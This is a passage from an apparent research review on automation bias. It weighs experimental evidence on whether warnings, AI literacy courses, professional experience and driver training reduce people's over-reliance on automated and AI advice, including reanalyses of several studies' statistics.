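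In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the false diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who accepted it had looked at all the readings they needed. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of the four said that a flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much lower than normal. Only one of the 11 understood that the readings contradicted the aid, and this student could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, 73 could recall the readings correctly.

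Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It makes an order to check seem less useful, since a person can obey it just by clicking through the information. A log of the clicks would have shown these students verifying the diagnosis perfectly, so such a log could badly mislead an employer trying to judge whether a warning had worked.

### Telling people how a system errs

Some later experiments replaced the general warning with a specific figure. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. In one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. It classified 83% of the images correctly in both settings.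 All participants knew the aid was imperfect, but only half were told, before each setting, its false-alarm rate and whether to expect it to find more or fewer mines.

To judge the effect, Knocton and colleagues separated two aspects of performance. One is sensitivity, or how well a person can tell images with a mine from images without one. The other is response bias, or how ready the person is to report a mine when in doubt. Both come from the share of mines correctly reported (H) and the share of mine-free images wrongly reported (F), after a function *z* has converted each share into a position on the normal curve:

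sensitivity = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

response bias = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

The aid's sensitivity was about 2 in both settings, but its response bias went from roughly 0.2 to −0.3, meaning it became more likely to report a mine.

When the aid raised more alarms, participants who did not know its false-alarm rate reported mines more readily themselves, while those who knew the rate barely changed how readily they did so. Those who knew the rate also trusted the aid more, although they had heard more about its mistakes. But knowing the rate did not improve their sensitivity, so they did not find more mines for the same number of false alarms of their own.

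In principle, participants could have made some use of the percentage they were given. The aid's figures imply that in the cautious setting, 87% of its boxes contained a mine, as did 20% of the images it left unmarked. In the other setting, the figures were 79% and 12%. A participant who worked this out would have looked harder at unmarked images in the cautious setting and at boxes in the other, but that is a lot to work out from one percentage. Looking harder also helps only people who can recognise a mine, and they can't learn that skill from a statistic. After some practice, participants were 84% accurate without the aid and 81% or 82% accurate with it.

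*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* describes two experiments in which people heard that an automated system was more reliable or less reliable than it really was. At first they believed what they had heard. Those who were told it was more reliable had corrected their view after the first day, but those who were told it was less reliable underrated it to the end. The groups still hardly differed in how much they used the automation, and their use generally stayed the same or grew with experience. An exaggerated warning may therefore leave people with a lasting bad impression of a system that they continue to use as before.

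*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a more detailed demonstration of a system's faults, an exercise in debugging an AI system that was meant to help users judge when to rely on it. The exercise did not produce the expected improvement. The paper advises care in showing people a system's weaknesses, because they may focus on them and then rely on the system too little.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

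*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and the experiments largely support this for instructions alone. After the most successful lesson, students still followed 43% of the automation's wrong instructions, and a similar lesson had no measurable benefit for pilots. The conclusion is too pessimistic if training includes exposure to failures, which cut commission errors from nine to two among Reichenbach and colleagues' students. However, two students who had seen the aid fail still followed it the next time.

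Most of the participants were students working for course credit or a few dozen euros, and nobody could be harmed. People with more at stake might check more carefully. But the one group of professionals trained about automation bias did not benefit from the training, so there is little reason to assume that the students' results understate how much instruction can help.

The frequency of failures is a more serious limitation, and it could distort the results in either direction. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the aid went wrong 12 times in 67 minutes of flying, or about once every five and a half minutes. Bahner and colleagues' aid failed three times in 100 minutes. A warning probably works better when failures confirm it within minutes than it would on the job. But people who had no special instruction also learn from frequent failures, as Bahner's warned-only group did from the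 tenth fault. That narrows the gap between the groups and could hide some of the benefit of training.

The comparison groups in Skitka's and Knocton's experiments, like Bahner's warned-only group, already knew the aid was imperfect. A person who believes the aid never errs might gain much more from a simple warning than any of these students did.

None of the experiments tested whether knowing the risks of automation protects people's skills. Manzey and colleagues measured manual skill in their 56-student study by taking the aid away at the end. Over a few hours, most students had become better at stabilising a faulty system by hand, but those whose aid had carried out the repairs for them had not. The researchers did not vary what the students knew about skill loss, so the result can't show whether a warning would have led them to practise more or keep more of the skill.

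Researchers could study these questions outside the laboratory by staging failures at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which an investigator deliberately makes a working AI system perform worse, for example by inserting a small but important mistake into a diagnosis it gives a doctor. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis may be over-reliant. The paper presents drills as a test, but a doctor who later learned of the mistake would also have the kind of experience that made Bahner's trainees more careful. Drills could be as rare as real failures and could take place months after a lesson, when its effect is most in doubt. A hospital would have to be certain of catching every planted mistake before it reached a patient.

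## Experiments with AI advice: warnings, AI education and professional training

In most experiments with AI advice, participants make one judgement at a time, unlike in the experiments with simulated cockpits and process plants. An AI recommends a diagnosis or a job applicant, and a person accepts or overrules the recommendation. Because the AI gives a recommendation for every case, researchers can count commission errors but learn little about omission errors.

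People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and researchers call a tendency to do this algorithm aversion. A warning that made people doubt everything an AI recommended would prevent commission errors, but it would lower their overall accuracy if the AI was usually right and they were not. How useful a warning is therefore depends on how much wrong advice and how much correct advice it leads people to reject.

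### Warnings before the task

The lightest intervention is a few sentences that people read before they start the task. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine they were personnel managers. They had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, and then did the same for a branch manager's job. A dashboard rated how well each applicant fitted the job. For each job, the researchers made the dashboard misjudge three applicants. It overrated two who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

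Everyone read a short description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning.

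The warning about errors led people to do some extra checking. For the marketing job, people who had read it opened about 15 pages of detail on the applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with about eight for people who had read only the description. For the branch manager's job, they spent 32 seconds instead of 15 reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure of checking, although people who read it said they felt more responsible. Mosier and her colleagues had found much the same when they held pilots accountable for their performance.

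Neither message led to better choices. Of the five suitable applicants for the marketing job, people warned about errors chose 4.39 on average, people reminded of their responsibility chose 4.16, and people given neither message chose 4.10. For the branch manager's job, the averages were 4.39, 4.19 and 4.46 respectively. None of these differences was significant. There was little room for improvement, since even people given neither message chose more than four of the five. Participants also spent some of their extra effort where it could not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. They could discover these only on the applicants' own pages, but for the branch manager's job the clear increase was in time spent on the chatbot transcripts.

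The warned group still rated its decisions more highly than the group with no message, at 4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale. Two of the four questions used for that rating were about how thoroughly people had checked, so they may have been rating their effort. Even so, someone who feels surer of a decision that is no better has less reason to ask a colleague to check it. The experiment can't show whether the warning made people distrust accurate AI ratings, because everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, and choosing an overrated applicant lowered the score in the same way as passing over a suitable one.

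In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used a task that distinguishes the two mistakes. Participants judged from images of tissue whether a patient had an invented disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. They classified 60 images with an AI's recommendation above each one, and then 25 more with the AI switched off. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of the two colours. Participants had to pass a practice test first, so they knew the rule and could see when a recommendation broke it.

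The experiment on how to phrase a warning involved 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. On the ten images with wrong advice, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. Students who read about the error rate did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the later part of the assisted task. They did not differ significantly from students who read the same accuracy expressed as a success rate. The data therefore support a weaker claim than Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy.

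The students' estimates of the AI's error rate suggest that the warning did not work by correcting a mistaken belief. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. Students who had read nothing about it guessed 22%, compared with 27% for those who had read about errors and 35% for those who had read about accuracy. The students who had read nothing therefore knew roughly how often the AI failed, but they still followed more of its wrong advice than the other groups did.

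Another experiment tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on 17% of the images with wrong advice, compared with about 30% for those who did not. Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 165 new people using the AI and found almost no difference, 32% with the warning and 35% without. Averaged over everyone in both experiments, the error rate was 24% with the warning and 32% without, a reduction of about a quarter. This is similar to the one-third reduction that Skitka and her colleagues obtained with a lesson on automation bias. But the two results differ so much that the true effect could easily be much smaller or larger.

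The repeat experiment also had a group of 78 people who read the warning and then worked without any AI. They got only 4% of the same ten images wrong, so the images were easy to classify without advice. People who had both the warning and the AI made about eight times as many errors on these images.

The AI continued to influence people after the researchers switched it off. On new images with the same mix of colours, people who had used the AI without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for people who had used it with a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI. The evidence for this is a little weaker than they suggest, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly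 from each other. But the warned group made fewer of these errors than the unwarned group in all three experiments, so the warning probably gives some protection.

Other researchers have tried to change people's attitude to AI instead of giving them information. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) primed radiologists' attitudes to AI before they examined mammograms with its suggestions. Vicente and Matute cite the study as evidence that encouraging a negative attitude does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. They also describe an experiment in which people followed incorrect recommendations even after reading that the AI was not always correct and that they could contradict it. Participants who formed a bad impression of the AI at the start were more reluctant to follow it, much as Bahner's trainees became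 careful after meeting real failures.

### The price of doubting correct advice

Because Vicente and Matute report errors for every kind of image, it is possible to add up what the general warning gained and lost. These are the average numbers of errors per person in the repeat experiment:

| Group | On the 10 images the AI got wrong | On the 50 images the AI got right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
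| Used the AI, no warning | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Used the AI, with warning | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| No AI, with warning | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

People who read the warning made, on average, 0.3 fewer errors where the AI was wrong and 0.2 more where it was right, or 0.1 fewer overall in 60 images. Differences this small could be chance. In the earlier run, where the warning seemed to work, people who read it made about 1.25 fewer errors on the wrong recommendations and 0.15 more on the correct ones. So there is little sign that warned people rejected good advice. But in this task they could see at a glance that most of the correct advice was correct, and a warning is more likely to do harm when people can't easily tell whether the advice is correct.

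*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how physicians responded to correct and wrong advice from a language model, though it did not test a warning. The 46 physicians answered 71% of medical questions correctly by themselves and 83% with the model's help. The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each one supported its answer. When they saw no supporting source, they adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. When they saw one, they adopted 77% of the correct advice and resisted only 35% of the wrong advice.

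Suppose that a warning could make doctors who behave like the trusting group, with a supporting source, behave like the sceptical group, without one. Call the share of disagreements in which the AI is right *p*, the share of correct advice that doctors adopt *a*, and the share of wrong advice that they resist *r*. If either the doctor or the AI is right in every disagreement, the share that ends in a correct answer is

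*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If doctors disagree with the AI in 100 cases and the AI is right in 80 of them, trusting doctors end up with 0.77 × 80 + 0.35 × 20, or about 69 correct answers. Sceptical doctors end up with 0.34 × 80 + 0.92 × 20, or about 46. The imaginary warning cuts commission errors from 13 to about two, but doctors also reject 53 pieces of correct advice instead of 18, so they end up with 23 fewer correct answers overall. Counting only commission errors would make the warning look like a success.

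If the AI is right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, the order is reversed, with about 52 correct answers for the trusting doctors and 69 for the sceptical ones. Assuming that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, scepticism is the better policy when the AI is right in fewer than 57% of its disagreements with the doctor. The share of disagreements in which the AI is right may be very different from its accuracy over all cases. As AI improves relative to the people who supervise it, that share should rise, and general scepticism will cause more mistakes.

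A real warning would probably not change anyone this much. The physicians also had some reason to trust answers with supporting sources, because those answers may have been correct more often. Still, the calculation shows why a fall in commission errors is not enough to call a warning successful. The most useful warning would help people resist more of the wrong advice without adopting less of the correct advice.

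### Teaching people about AI

People may need more than a warning to tell good AI advice from bad, and many hope that education will be enough. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define AI literacy roughly as the competence to use AI tools effectively and beneficially. They list teaching it among the proposed remedies for AI's effects on human judgement, but call the usefulness of such remedies "highly context-dependent". One difficulty is that people often hand work to an AI because it is convenient. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People who have learned a great deal about AI may still not want to make that effort.

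Some courses therefore teach habits as well as facts. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for middle-school students changed how they used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. Earlier research had found that students of this age often struggled to choose good prompts and to challenge unsatisfactory answers. They may know how to question an explanation from another source but not think to question a fluent, confident answer from a language model. The paper recommends judging AI courses by what students do as well as by what they say about themselves. However, Kupfer and colleagues' study shows that people can check more without making better decisions.

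*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also reports a randomised trial, with doctors who had taken a much longer course. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references or both. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

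Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14-point gap across all six cases implies a gap of about 28 points on those three.

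Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can show whether bias persists after training but not whether training reduces it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. According to its registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial was meant to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, which does not require an untrained group.

The 14-point gap is probably too large even as a measure of the bias that remained after training. The doctors in the comparison group had correct advice in every case, which presumably helped them. A doctor who noticed and ignored all three planted errors would have shown no automation bias, but he would have had to work out those cases unaided and might well have scored lower than a colleague who had been given the right answers. A third group working without the AI would have shown how much of the gap came from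 harmful advice and how much from missing help. The training does not seem to have made the doctors dismissive of the AI, since those who received only correct recommendations could not have reached 90.5% by rejecting many of them.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether cues about a model's accuracy help physicians who have already been trained in AI. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate the model had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the case scores. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who had only the training, with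 an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

So doctors who had taken a course on AI still did better when help came with the case. The traffic light was more than a reminder like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, because it showed doctors which recommendations to worry about. A doctor could raise his score simply by believing the lights, which would mean relying on a second automated aid to supervise the first. The trial's result combines all six cases, so it is unclear whether a red light sometimes led doctors to reject a correct recommendation.

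Medical teachers have begun to combine instruction about AI with practice using it. In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then used an application with a built-in AI chatbot for diagnostic reasoning. A useful next step would be to randomise which students hear the lecture before the exercise. Comparing the two groups' mistakes would show what the lecture added, which neither of the trials with trained doctors can do.

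### Professional experience

Doctors' ordinary training might protect them better than a course on AI, since they have to know what a tumour looks like to notice that the AI has missed one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

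When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even they were usually misled. Inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Nobody had taught them about automation bias, and seeing ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them more trusting than they would be of a product with a mixed record.

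Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a weaker effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first unaided and then two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The more experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, so those who relied on it less may have missed good advice as well as avoiding bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues' measure of reliance does not distinguish between the two, so the result does not establish that experience makes people safer. The researchers also did not assign experience at random, so other differences between junior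 and senior pathologists could explain part of the pattern.

### Does general knowledge of AI help?

Knowing about AI is different from knowing about tumours, and researchers have mostly studied its effects by comparing people who already know different amounts about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In a control condition they received no advice.

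As knowledge rose, automation bias followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident before further learning makes them more realistic. On this account, a short introduction to AI could leave a complete beginner more inclined to over-rely on it. But the survey compared different people at one moment rather than following them as they learned, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from those who know little in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. Real expertise was also rare, with only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answering both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

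Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, where all students learn something about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the original survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time.

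Those percentages understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the AI when it was wrong, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues report similar rates of algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice, for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests otherwise. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed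 with the person. If that is right, someone who gave the correct answer, heard the AI agree and kept to it would count as having rejected correct advice. The similar percentages would then be very weak evidence about whether the cadets were too sceptical.

The cadets' lower rate of commission errors is more convincing, but it doesn't show that knowing about AI protected them. They were much better at the task itself. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The public also did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. Cadets also differ from other students in ways that West Point didn't teach them, including having chosen to apply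 there.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, accuracy in practice, attitudes to AI and an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, and the gap between the cadets and the public remained. But a higher score on the index did not predict fewer commission errors once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. If knowledge of AI explained the cadets' advantage, one would expect the better-informed people within each group to have made fewer errors too. The index may be too crude to detect this, or the advantage may come from something else, such as military training in making decisions under pressure. To find out whether the AI teaching was responsible, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the cadets and test both halves in the same week.

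## Driving experiments: what instruction changes in drivers' attention and reactions

Unlike a doctor with an AI adviser, a driver supervising a partly automated car has to notice without a prompt that the car is about to make a mistake. If knowing the risks mainly helps people make deliberate choices, it should help drivers less than it helps doctors. Driving simulators suit this question because researchers can record where drivers look and how soon they take over.

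### A lesson about the car or a lesson about the driver

In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) compared limitation-focused training, responsibility-focused training and no training among 47 drivers. Each lesson was a video of about eight minutes, one on the system's limits and the other on the driver's duty to watch the road. DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), describes the experiment in more detail and gives an earlier analysis of 40 drivers.

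The simulated car controlled its own speed and helped the driver stay in the lane. Its attention monitor showed a red eye symbol when the driver had looked away from the road for three seconds and began beeping at four. A touchscreen beside the dashboard offered a distracting task, in which drivers scrolled through phrases to find a match, much like searching for a song. Participants believed that a bonus depended on how well they drove and did the task.

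Each driver met eight hazards in four drives of about six and a half minutes. The automation could brake in time for only half of the hazards. There were no alarms to warn of a hazard, but drivers could look for clues in the traffic. For example, a car closing in on a slow truck in the next lane might be about to pull out.

When there were no such clues, drivers who had learned about their responsibility made fewer glances of three seconds or more at the touchscreen than either of the other groups. In the earlier analysis, they made 75% fewer than untrained drivers (uncertainty range 35% to 90%) and 65% fewer than drivers who had learned about limits (4% to 87%). The total share of time spent looking at the touchscreen did not differ significantly. The lesson therefore seems to have led drivers to take shorter looks without making them much less interested in the task. Shorter looks are still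 useful, because a car at the simulator's highway speed covers about 80 metres in three seconds.

The results for takeover time are less favourable to training. DeGuzman and Donmez found that drivers who had learned about limits took over later than both other groups, and that drivers who had learned about responsibility were no faster than those with no training. In the thesis, which had seven fewer drivers, the responsibility group was faster than both other groups. Only the difference between the two lessons appears in both analyses. The responsibility group's advantage over no training did not appear in the slightly larger sample.

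The thesis also reports that neither lesson detectably changed whether drivers took over or how small the gap to the vehicle ahead became, which are measures closer to safety than gaze. There were only 16 collisions, too few to analyse separately. The evidence for responsibility-focused training therefore comes more from where drivers looked than from accidents they avoided.

Before the test, however, all the drivers, including the untrained ones, completed a drive in which the car ahead braked suddenly twice, once too hard for the automation to handle. DeGuzman included this drive so that participants would adjust their trust to what the system could do. In effect, all three groups had been exposed to an automation failure, which may be why the untrained drivers took over as quickly as they did.

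At the end of the session, the groups in the thesis did not differ significantly in what they knew about the automation's limits or how much they trusted it. In Lee and See's model, a lesson works by changing beliefs and trust. Here behaviour changed without a detectable change in either, although a sample of 40 could easily miss one. Perhaps drivers followed the lesson's instructions without revising their opinion of the car. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no such effect, but that message was about consequences and did not tell them specifically where to look.

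The two videos differed in format as well as message. The responsibility video had moving scenes, including recordings of drivers and of the simulator, while the limits video used still pictures. DeGuzman acknowledges that people may have paid less attention to the still pictures.

### Why a list of limits may not help

Surprisingly, drivers who had learned about limits took over later than drivers who had learned nothing. When a car ahead moved oddly, the drivers taught about limits may have lost time working out whether this was one of the situations listed in the video. Drivers who had learned only that they were in charge would not have needed to make that check before braking. DeGuzman offers a related explanation, that the responsibility lesson made drivers less uncertain about their own role. The experiment did not test either explanation.

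Drivers given a list of the automation's weaknesses may also assume that anything not on it is safe. A driver who has learned that the automation handles fog and faded lane markings poorly may relax on a clear day on a well-marked road, and then meet a hazard that wasn't on the list.

Drivers also have trouble remembering lists of limits. They tend to forget the ones they never encounter, and most come up rarely. What they remember may not apply to the next car they drive. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, reviewed the manuals of 12 carmakers and found different names and operating speeds for the same functions.

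In an earlier online experiment, DeGuzman tested how similar video lessons affected people's judgment. Participants watched dashcam clips and said whether they would rely on the automation or take over. Both lessons lowered their trust in situations that the automation might not handle. The limits lesson also lowered trust in situations that the automation should handle, and made people more inclined to take over regardless of the situation. Lee and See would call this a loss of specific trust, which a list of limits is meant to build.

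Two participants who had never used such a system said after the lesson on the automation's limits that they would not use one, because it had too many limits and no clear benefit. But 15% of participants in the online experiment said after training that they would be more likely to do other things while using the automation. Just under half of them meant activities that would not take their eyes off the road, but a few experienced users thought they could now text briefly.

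Some evidence does support teaching limits. DeGuzman cites other studies in which drivers who knew more about the limits of adaptive cruise control took over sooner when they met one. Her own simulator experiment also suggests that an example can help. Both of her videos mentioned vehicles changing lanes ahead. When this happened in the simulator, the odds that a driver prepared in advance, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake, were 4.7 times as high in the responsibility group as in the untrained group. The responsibility group had no such advantage in events that neither video had mentioned. DeGuzman suggests making the driver's responsibility the main message and illustrating it with a few limits.

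In an experiment by Singer and others, cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, training that emphasised a car's capabilities instead of its limits made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate.

### Five-minute briefings in Japan

A Japanese simulator experiment published in 2026 found some benefit from explaining how a system works. The 55 participants, who had never used partial driving automation, each heard one of three briefings of about five minutes. The minimal briefing said that the car would steer and control its speed, and that the driver must monitor the road and take over when an alert sounded. The capability-focused briefing explained how the cameras detected other vehicles and why poor weather could impair them. The limitation-focused briefing concentrated on the conditions in which the system might stop working.

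The participants then supervised the automation for 15 minutes on a simulated expressway, at about 80 km/h. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the car sounded an alert and displayed a request to take over.

Trust rose in all three briefing groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, it went from 59 to 68 in the minimal group, from 51 to 64 in the capability group and from 52 to 72 in the limitation group. Most of the increase had come by the end of a short practice drive. People who had heard about the system's limits still came to trust it more after a few uneventful minutes, as one would expect if daily experience outweighs a warning.

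People whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, though the correlation was weak (0.30). The limitation group reported mind-wandering for 39% of the drive, compared with 28% for the minimal group and 29% for the capability group. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that hearing about limits keeps people alert.

The median takeover time was 2.1 seconds in the capability group, 2.8 in the limitation group and 2.7 in the minimal group. Only the difference between the capability and limitation groups was statistically significant. The capability group also looked more at the car's displays when another vehicle cut in. This may have helped them understand the alert sooner, but it also took their eyes off the road.

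Explaining the sensors may not help drivers who get no alert. In another experiment that DeGuzman cites, people who had learned how the sensors worked were no better than untrained people at judging when to take over.

### What groups of 15 to 20 can detect

The capability briefing may have been better than the minimal one. The typical gap between those two groups was 0.57 seconds, almost as large as the 0.63 seconds between the capability and limitation groups. Only the second gap was statistically significant, partly because takeover times varied more in the minimal group, where one driver took 22.9 seconds.

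A rule of thumb gives the smallest true difference between two averages that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. Takeover times in the capability and limitation groups had a standard deviation of about 0.67 seconds. The analysis used 14 times from the first group and 21 from the second, although the second group had only 20 people. With those numbers, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.65 seconds. A briefing that saved 0.3 seconds would be useful, because a car at 80 km/h travels nearly seven metres in that time, but the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a benefit that small.

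Mind-wandering varied even more from person to person. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. If a briefing had cut mind-wandering from 30% of the drive to 20%, the experiment would probably have missed the effect.

Small groups can also exaggerate an effect, because only large differences reach significance, and those tend to be the ones that chance has enlarged. DeGuzman's 75% reduction in long glances may be exaggerated too, since her earlier analysis had only 13 or 14 drivers in each group. An experiment needs more than 60 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable result for an eight-minute video.

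### Teaching drivers about their own attention

The lessons described so far taught people about the car or their duty to watch it. They did not explain that a driver's attention is likely to fade even if he accepts that duty. Two other experiments came closer to teaching this.

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) is a study of 60 people for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by North American motoring clubs. The researchers divided them into three equal groups, and everyone watched a video about what three driver-assistance systems did, how to switch them on and off, and when they might not work. One group also learned that drivers trust automation too much, become less aware of the traffic around them and wrongly believe they can safely use a phone. Another group got feedback on their answers to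 a quiz.

The lesson on drivers' weaknesses did not help people decide when to switch a system off or switch it off faster. Across the three groups, between 68% and 72% of decisions were right. Drivers who made the right decision took about ten seconds to switch the system off after it reached one of its limits, whichever lesson they had received. Feedback improved quiz scores the most, particularly for adaptive cruise control, but did not improve decisions on the road.

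Drivers who had learned about their own weaknesses did keep a steadier position in the lane, with about 15% less variation than the group that saw only the basic video, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But the researchers measured this while the drivers were steering by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how well they supervised the automation.

A lesson about attention also had little chance to help in this test. Each drive lasted two minutes at most, and the instructions told participants to watch for the system's limits and switch it off when they saw one. Hardly anyone's mind has time to wander under those conditions. The automation kept working perfectly when it reached a supposed limit, so drivers who left it on never saw it fail. In effect, the test measured whether drivers could recall the limits and recognize them while driving. This was not easy, as only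 48% responded correctly to faded lane markings, although the video had covered them shortly before.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, obtained better results with a different kind of automation, Level 3, which lets drivers do other things until the car asks them to take over. The 48 participants had held a licence for less than a year. A third received only basic instructions. Another third discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, how a demanding task slows a person's return to driving, and their own legal responsibility. The rest had the same lesson and then practised taking over four times, with feedback.

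Both trained groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the group with basic instructions. They also made fewer glances of more than two seconds at a screen showing arithmetic or memory tasks. The share of time they spent looking at the road was higher by 11 percentage points with the lesson alone and by 13 with the lesson plus practice. Adding practice to the lesson did not make takeovers faster, but it led drivers to look around more widely and find the takeovers less demanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

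This is the best sign in these experiments that instruction covering human weaknesses can improve behaviour. But the lesson combined several messages, so the experiment cannot show whether the part about distraction helped. The lesson also addressed distraction rather than boredom. Every takeover came with a spoken request that gave drivers six or ten seconds' notice, so they had to respond quickly but did not have to notice a failure for themselves. None of these experiments isolated the effect of teaching drivers how attention fades during a long, quiet drive.

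### New hazards and later drives

An eight-minute video can't cover every hazard, so training has to help with situations it never mentioned. In DeGuzman's earlier analysis, the responsibility group took over sooner both in events the video had mentioned and in events it had not, but preparing in advance improved only in the events it had mentioned. A general message about responsibility may therefore make people readier to act in any situation, while recognising what is about to happen takes knowledge of that particular situation. Similarly, Bahner's trainees became careful only about the kind of failure they had met.

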